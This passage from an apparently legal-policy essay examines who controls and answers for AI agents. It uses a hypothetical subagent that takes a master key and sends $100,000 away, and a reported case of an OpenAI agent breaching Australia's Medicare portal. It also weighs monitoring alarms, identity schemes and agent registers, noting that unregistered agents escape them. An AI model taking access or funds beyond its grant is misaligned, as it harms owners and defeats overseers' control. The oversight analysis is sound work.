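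The proposal fits the facts of agents' mistakes well, but its legal analogies are weaker. Yao compares an agent that picks its own methods to an independent contractor, whose client usually isn't liable for the contractor's methods. A human contractor would then have to pay, but an AI agent can't, so Yao makes the developer or deployer pay instead. The law doesn't normally hold the maker of a contractor's tools liable for the contractor's mistakes. "Developer or deployer" also doesn't settle who is liable in the Harbour case, because P and Harbour each fill one of those roles.

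A second difficulty is that the company most likely to be sued may control the log. Yao would let courts draw conclusions against a company whose records are missing or suspiciously incomplete, which would give P a good reason to keep proper records. Yao also accepts that delegation among several agents will complicate the evidence. For example, S2's log might show an order from O but not why O gave it.

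### Two losses at Harbour

In the first loss, X keeps the $800 and delivers nothing. In the second, S2 opens the backup, takes the master key and sends all $100,000 to a stranger's wallet.

| Loss | Right-of-control test | Factual-control test | Benefit test |
|---|---|---|---|
| X keeps the $800 | Quay pays | Quay pays if it can make X spend the money or can extract the key; otherwise Harbour bears the loss | Quay pays if it receives the money |
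| S2 sends away the $100,000 | Harbour bears the loss | Harbour bears the loss, perhaps with P, until the transfer; the stranger has control afterwards | The stranger pays, if anyone can find them |

Under the right-of-control test, Quay owes Harbour the goods or a refund because it put X to work and had the right to direct it. If Quay denied that X could take payments in advance, instructions on its website for customers to pay X would probably be enough to refute this.

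The factual-control test could clear Quay of liability because nobody at the firm can open X's wallet. A dishonest seller could exploit this by letting its agent generate the only key, taking customers' money, and truthfully saying that no human controlled the wallet. The benefit test could also clear Quay, which gains nothing if the $800 stays in X's wallet forever.

The $100,000 is different because Harbour lost its own money and no outsider is asking it to pay. Under the right-of-control test, Harbour bears the loss because it was entitled to direct S2. Classing S2's conduct as a frolic might spare Harbour from paying other people for what S2 did, but it wouldn't return the money to the wallet.

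The factual-control test identifies different people depending on the moment at which a court assesses control. Before the theft, Harbour could have moved the money, and P might have been able to stop S2 if S2 was running on P's servers. A minute later, the stranger had complete control. Under the benefit test, the stranger should return the money, which is plainly right but of little use if nobody can identify them.

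The right-of-control test works best for the first loss. It is a reasonable starting point for the second, because Harbour left the backup within S2's reach, but it doesn't account for anything P did wrong. Harbour could still sue P for carelessness. If a Californian court found Harbour 70% at fault and P 30%, P would owe $30,000. In many other states Harbour would get nothing, because it was more than half to blame. P's contract might also cap what P owes its own customer, perhaps at a year's fees.

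### Should Harbour answer for the whole chain?

There is a strong case for making the deployer responsible to outsiders for everything its agents and subagents do. Harbour decided to use agents, hopes to profit from them and can cancel their keys. If O starts 50 subagents that run on models from four providers, and one subagent orders furniture that Harbour never pays for, the shop should simply be able to bill Harbour.

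This rule also gives Harbour a reason to start fewer subagents and limit what each can do. If a provider was to blame, Harbour can try to recover the money from it, since Harbour has a contract with the provider and the shop doesn't.

That last step is the weak point. Frankfurt Kurnit explains that a business can ask its AI supplier to cover losses from unauthorised conduct, while the supplier can try to disclaim liability for them. A large bank might win that negotiation, but a company of Harbour's size would probably have to accept P's standard terms. P would then have less reason to make its agents safer.

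Some invented figures show why this matters. Suppose P has 10,000 customers like Harbour, and each has a 2% chance every year of losing $100,000 because an agent takes a key it shouldn't. Either side can reduce the risk:

- **The customer** can move its backup for $200, which cuts the chance to 0.1%. The expected saving is 1.9% × $100,000 = $1,900 a year.
- **The provider** can make its agents ask before using any key nobody gave them. This costs $500,000 a year, or $50 per customer, and halves the chance. The expected saving is 1% × $100,000 = $1,000 for each customer that hasn't moved its backup.

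If customers bear every loss, Harbour has good reason to move its backup. But P would be spending $500,000 to prevent losses that fall on other people, and no single customer would pay that much to save $1,000. P might spend the money anyway to attract customers, if they could tell that its agents were safer. If P bears every loss, Harbour has less reason to spend $200 on its backup.

The provider's safeguard costs $50 and would still save an average of $525 per customer even if half the customers had moved their backups. This is a good reason to make the provider pay a share of the loss when it leaves out a cheap safeguard. The provider can also change all its agents at once, while each customer can fix only its own setup.

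Providers can reasonably object that they don't know where their customers keep their keys, and P shouldn't have to pay merely because its agent was involved. But P decided whether the agent would ask for confirmation, what it would record and what warnings customers would see. Courts have already allowed claims against companies other than the deployer. In Mobley v. Workday, a federal court in California let job applicants pursue discrimination claims against Workday, which supplied employers with AI screening tools, on the theory that it had acted as the employers' agent.

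The two arguments are compatible if the deployer pays outsiders in full and then recovers part of the money from a provider that was also at fault. For Harbour, that seems the fairest arrangement. The case for making the provider pay first is stronger for a consumer like Maria, because she can't test the agent or negotiate its terms.

Outsiders may also need a direct claim against the provider when the deployer is insolvent. If S2 damaged Quay's computers and then emptied Harbour's wallet, Quay could win its case against Harbour and still collect nothing. Insurance could cover Quay's loss, and an insurer might charge Harbour more until Ines moved the backup.

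## Which test works for oversight

A court looks at a loss that has already happened and can wait months for the evidence. Ines needs to find out that S2 can read the backup while nobody has yet opened it. A test of control is useful for oversight if it meets four requirements:

1. It gives a warning before harm occurs.
2. The overseer can apply it with records it already has or can get quickly.
3. It covers new subagents as soon as they start.
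4. It leads to someone who can stop the chain, for example by cancelling a key or switching off an agent.

That person doesn't have to be rich or at fault. A night-shift technician who can switch off O would do.

### How many false alarms are too many?

An overseer can act on much weaker evidence than a court. An American civil court normally makes a company pay only if its liability is more likely than not, because a mistake takes money from someone who owed nothing. A false alarm may take only a few minutes of Ines's time. Suppose each check takes $20 worth of her time and saves $100,000 if the alarm is real. Checking is worthwhile if the chance of a real alarm exceeds $20/$100,000, or one in 5,000.

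This holds only while Ines has time to check every alarm. Suppose Harbour's agents take 2,000 actions in a day, one of which starts a theft, and she can check ten alarms. If there are more than ten, she picks ten at random.

| | Broad alarm | Narrow alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of flagging the theft | 99% | 80% |
| Harmless actions flagged | 2%, or about 40 | 0.4%, or about 8 |
| Chance that Ines checks the theft | About 24% | 80% |

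The broad alarm is better at detecting theft, but Ines is much less likely to look at the theft it detects. People who face constant warnings may also start approving everything, or give their agents unrestricted access to make the warnings stop.

An alarm that pauses the agent automatically doesn't have to wait for Ines, but its mistakes do more harm. If P ran agents for 10,000 customers and wrongly paused 0.1% of them each day, ten businesses a day would find their bills hadn't gone out.

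### Comparing the tests

| Test | Warns before harm? | Does the overseer have the records? | Covers new subagents? | Leads to someone who can stop the chain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credentials | Yes | Yes, for its own systems | If each has its own credential | Usually, whoever can cancel the key |
| Reach | Yes | Rarely all of them | If somebody keeps the map up to date | Shows which access to remove |
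| Empowerment and POWER | In principle | Rarely | Depends on whose power the formula includes | No |
| Right of control | Yes | The parties do, but outsiders often don't | Usually, through the principal | Someone entitled to stop it, who may be unable to |
| Where the software runs | Yes | The provider does | Only on that provider's machines | Yes, whoever runs the machines |
| Factual control | Yes | Partly | No | Only if a person can use or cancel the key |
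| Beneficial ownership | Yes | Banks often do | No | An owner, who may have no off-switch |
| Benefit | Seldom | In payment records | No | Rarely |
| Residual control right | Yes | Mostly, in contracts | Usually, through the owner | Usually, whoever can lock the agent out |
| Real authority | After enough decisions to count | The deployer does, if it logs approvals | If the log includes them | Shows who decides, not who can stop them |

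Reach is the best test for warnings. It included too many parties to be useful for liability, but Ines can easily deal with all of them by cancelling S2's cloud login.

To know whom to call if S2 has already taken the key, she needs a record of who can cancel each key and who runs each agent's machines, which a map of reach doesn't include. The right of control is less useful here than it was for liability, because Quay's right to give X orders won't stop X if it ignores them.

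Checking who has real authority helps overseers notice slow changes that neither the keys nor the map of reach would show, such as S1 taking over O's decisions.

### Four partial views of Harbour

Nobody has all the records needed to compute what Harbour's agents can reach. Suppose S2, like O, runs on P's servers.

| Overseer | Can see | Usually can't see | Can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | Harbour's keys, the wallet's payments and the list of who can open the backup store | Messages between O and S2, unless P shows them to her | Any other wallet key, and S2's cloud login |
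| P | What O and S2 do on its servers | That a file in Harbour's store contains the master key | O and S2 |
| Harbour's bank | Harbour's owners, its bank account and the public ledger | The agents and their grants | Payments from the bank account, but not from the wallet |
| A regulator | The public ledger and whatever companies report | Nearly everything else, until it asks | Whatever the law lets it order |

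P can see that O gives S2 orders, and Ines can see that S2 can open the store. They would have to combine their records to see O's whole route to the $100,000. The bank and the regulator might notice nothing until the money left the wallet, when it would be too late.

Each overseer therefore needs a test that suits its own records. Ines can check reach, at least inside Harbour. P can watch what agents do and compare customers, so it could notice if agents at 300 companies suddenly started opening backup files, a pattern no single customer would see. The bank can look for unusual payments and identify Harbour's owners. The regulator mostly needs to know which company to contact, so asking who runs the machines is a good place to start.

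Getting another party's records can be slow. ComplexDiscovery's *Ninth Circuit vacates Amazon injunction; AI agent logs emerge as eDiscovery issue* explains that the record of an agent's work may be split among the user's device, the user's account and the provider's servers, and that the provider deletes its part on its own schedule. A user who expects a lawsuit must preserve evidence, but that duty doesn't stop the provider from deleting its logs.

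In American lawsuits, a party must hand over documents in its "possession, custody, or control", but courts disagree about what control means. Some federal courts require a legal right to get the document, some add a duty to tell the other side about records that third parties hold, and others ask whether the party could get the document in practice. A customer who can export a chat history probably controls it under the legal-right approach, but the provider's internal logs are a harder case. Ines would do better to get a right to O's live logs into her contract with P before anything goes wrong.

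### Who knew about the Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI was running the agent internally, without the safeguards its public models usually have, and had asked it to research medical spending. The agent retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament to reconstruct who knew what.

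| Date in Australia | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaches the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the breach after reviewing billions of past runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for tips from the public |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff find the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
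| 15 September | The agency confirms that the portal is vulnerable |
| Nine days after the email | The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute, among others, have learned of the breach |

OpenAI ran the agent and had the records of what it did, but 54 days passed between the breach and the date by which its security team had documented it. Services Australia could protect the portal, but its staff didn't know about the problem for 84 days. An overseer may therefore need to find two parties, one that can stop the agent and one that can protect the resource. At Harbour, these would be P, which can stop S2, and Ines, who can move the backup.

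A list of permissions would have given no warning, because nobody had permitted the agent to use the non-public files. Asking who ran the machines would have identified OpenAI, but only if somebody in Canberra had known to ask.

The direct harm seems to have been small. OpenAI told the agency it had found no evidence of access to patient-level records or personal information. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct implications minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". OpenAI apologised in September for the breach and its slow response. White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* reports that OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, apologised again to members of parliament and described new internal measures against rogue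 agents.

The Australian government plans a regulator that could penalise AI companies for failing to report cybersecurity incidents quickly. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) adds that companies would have to report "misaligned behavior", in which a model acts against its developer's intentions. This reporting duty doesn't exist yet, and the official review of the OpenAI breach only asks the government to consider mandatory reporting with a deadline, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026).

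A deadline that started at discovery could have removed most of the 29 days between OpenAI's internal note and its email. Only closer monitoring could have shortened the 54 days before the note. The government would also need an address that somebody watches around the clock.

### Identifiers that stay with an agent

One way to combine the partial views is to give every agent an identifier that appears in everyone's records. If O had such an identifier, then Ines, P and a supplier could tell that their logs described the same agent.

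Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, propose an identity with four layers:

- **Algorithmic fingerprint:** a short code computed from the model, which changes if somebody replaces the model.
- **Behavioural fingerprint:** measurements of how the agent performs over time, which may reveal a replacement that the code misses.
- **Cryptographic identity:** an identifier based on a public key, which the agent proves is its own by signing with the matching private key.
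- **Delegation:** a signed, time-limited grant that ties the agent's actions to a human.

The delegation layer matters most for finding somebody to call, because a signed grant from Quay would connect X to Quay. X can already sign with its wallet key, but that only proves it is the same X as yesterday.

Unlike an ordinary login, the fingerprints show whether the software behind the credential is still the software that somebody approved. They could also cause many false alarms. If P updated its model, all 10,000 customers' agents would have a new algorithmic fingerprint, and each customer would have to find out whether the change was legitimate.

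Ramil and colleagues want agents to create their own identifiers because people can copy and retire agents at machine speed, on platforms that don't trust one another and share no registrar. But attackers could also create identifiers easily, and one person could make 10,000 valid identities in an afternoon. The delegation layer helps only if somebody has checked that the human at the other end of the delegation chain is real, so some kind of registrar may still be necessary.

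### A register with a person behind every agent

Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, accept the need for a registrar. Their November proposal, the Autonomy Under Law Architecture, would link every AI agent to a legal person on a register that other software could consult before dealing with the agent. For Harbour, it would work roughly like this:

1. Harbour registers O. The public entry doesn't name Harbour, but a separate service called a control plane keeps the full record.
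2. Harbour writes O's limits in ordinary legal language and pairs them with code that a computer can apply, such as a rule against paying more than $5,000 a day.
3. Before O can start S1, S1 needs its own entry beneath O's and a credential derived from O's. That credential can narrow O's powers but never widen them.
4. Before each act that the rules cover, a program called a legal interlock checks the limits. It can allow the act, deny it, escalate it, or forward it to the control plane for a decision.
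5. The control plane records each verdict and the grant behind it, without the business content of the exchange.
6. If Harbour revokes O's authority, the revocation also reaches every agent whose credential derives from O's.

When two companies' agents deal with each other, each side signs a statement of the rules it applied and the verdict it reached. Software compares the statements afterwards and records any mismatch. For especially serious acts, the companies can agree to require approval from both sides' interlocks before the act goes ahead.

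This design meets the four requirements better than any single test. It can block an act before it happens, creates the records an overseer needs, gives each subagent an entry before it first acts, and links each entry to a person or company that can revoke the authority. An overseer could still trace S1's actions to Harbour after S1 had stopped running. The design combines the credential test with the right of control because it records what each agent may do and on whose behalf.

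It can also catch some problems that narrowing misses, such as subagents that each stay within their own limits but together overspend O's allowance. Blycha and colleagues want the system to compare records across agents and detect transactions that break the rules only in combination, but that comparison may come after the money is spent.

S2 is a harder test. If the backup store took part in the proposed system and Harbour hadn't allowed S2 to open the file, the interlock would deny the attempt. Under that system, having a credential isn't enough to confer authority. But if S2 got the master key some other way, it could still move the money, because the stablecoin's ledger, like other ledgers today, would accept its signature without checking any register.

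### Privacy, cost and agents outside the register

Keeping Harbour's name off the public entry gives it some privacy, and a supplier would see only what it needed to rely on O's authority. But even without the content of each exchange, the control plane would hold Harbour's rules, its agents' powers and a list of their decisions, which would be very useful to a competitor or a thief. Blycha and colleagues would impose duties of confidentiality and accurate record-keeping on operators, which the parties could not waive by contract, but they acknowledge that the right regulation for operators isn't settled.

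The cost of the checks is also uncertain. Computers could probably handle most of them quickly, but somebody has to write the rules. A bank could hire lawyers and engineers. Harbour would probably accept a template from P, which would give P considerable influence over limits meant to express Harbour's wishes. Blycha and colleagues leave it to future simulations to show whether the system would keep copied agents under control, and at what cost.

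The most serious problem is agents that never register. The interlock can block an unauthorised copy only if the agent uses software that the interlock governs to make it. Someone who downloads an openly published model and runs it on their own computer can avoid the register completely. The system can then affect the agent only when a registered business refuses to deal with it.

Refusal would work well against an agent that needed banks, shops and cloud services, provided most of them took part, but it would do little against one that could steal what it needed. A register is therefore more useful for supervising honest companies' agents that go wrong than for finding criminals' agents. It would have helped with the Medicare breach only if OpenAI had registered an internal test agent and the rules had covered what that agent did online.

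### What official guidance assumes about control

Governments have begun to issue guidance for agents, but they start from different ideas of control. Singapore released its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI on 22 January 2026. Raji and Bashir (2026) knew of no other formal framework specifically for such systems when they wrote their review, *Towards Agentic AI Governance*.

Singapore's framework describes agents as systems that usually plan and act with some independence, over several steps, to achieve a user-defined goal. The definition depends on what the system does, not on its permissions. It also treats the user much like a principal, which brings it closest to the right-of-control test. The definition fits O, whose goals come from Ines. It fits S2 less well, because S2 gets its instructions from another agent, and an overseer would have to trace them back to find the user.

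The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a general framework for managing AI risks, which Raji and Bashir list among the existing rules and principles for AI. In February 2026, NIST also published a concept paper on using existing identity and authorisation standards with software agents. The concept paper's approach starts from the credential test. It would help Harbour keep O's actions separate from Ines's, but it would miss S2's route to the master key.

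Australia's plans come closer to a test of who could have stopped the agent. The review after the Medicare breach suggested a "failure to prevent" offence for a company that develops a model and doesn't take reasonable steps to stop it doing harm. Tony Burke, the minister for cybersecurity, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". The offence would give developers a strong reason to watch their agents. It would put less pressure on a deployer like Harbour, even though Ines is the only person in the case who both knows where the backup is and can move it.
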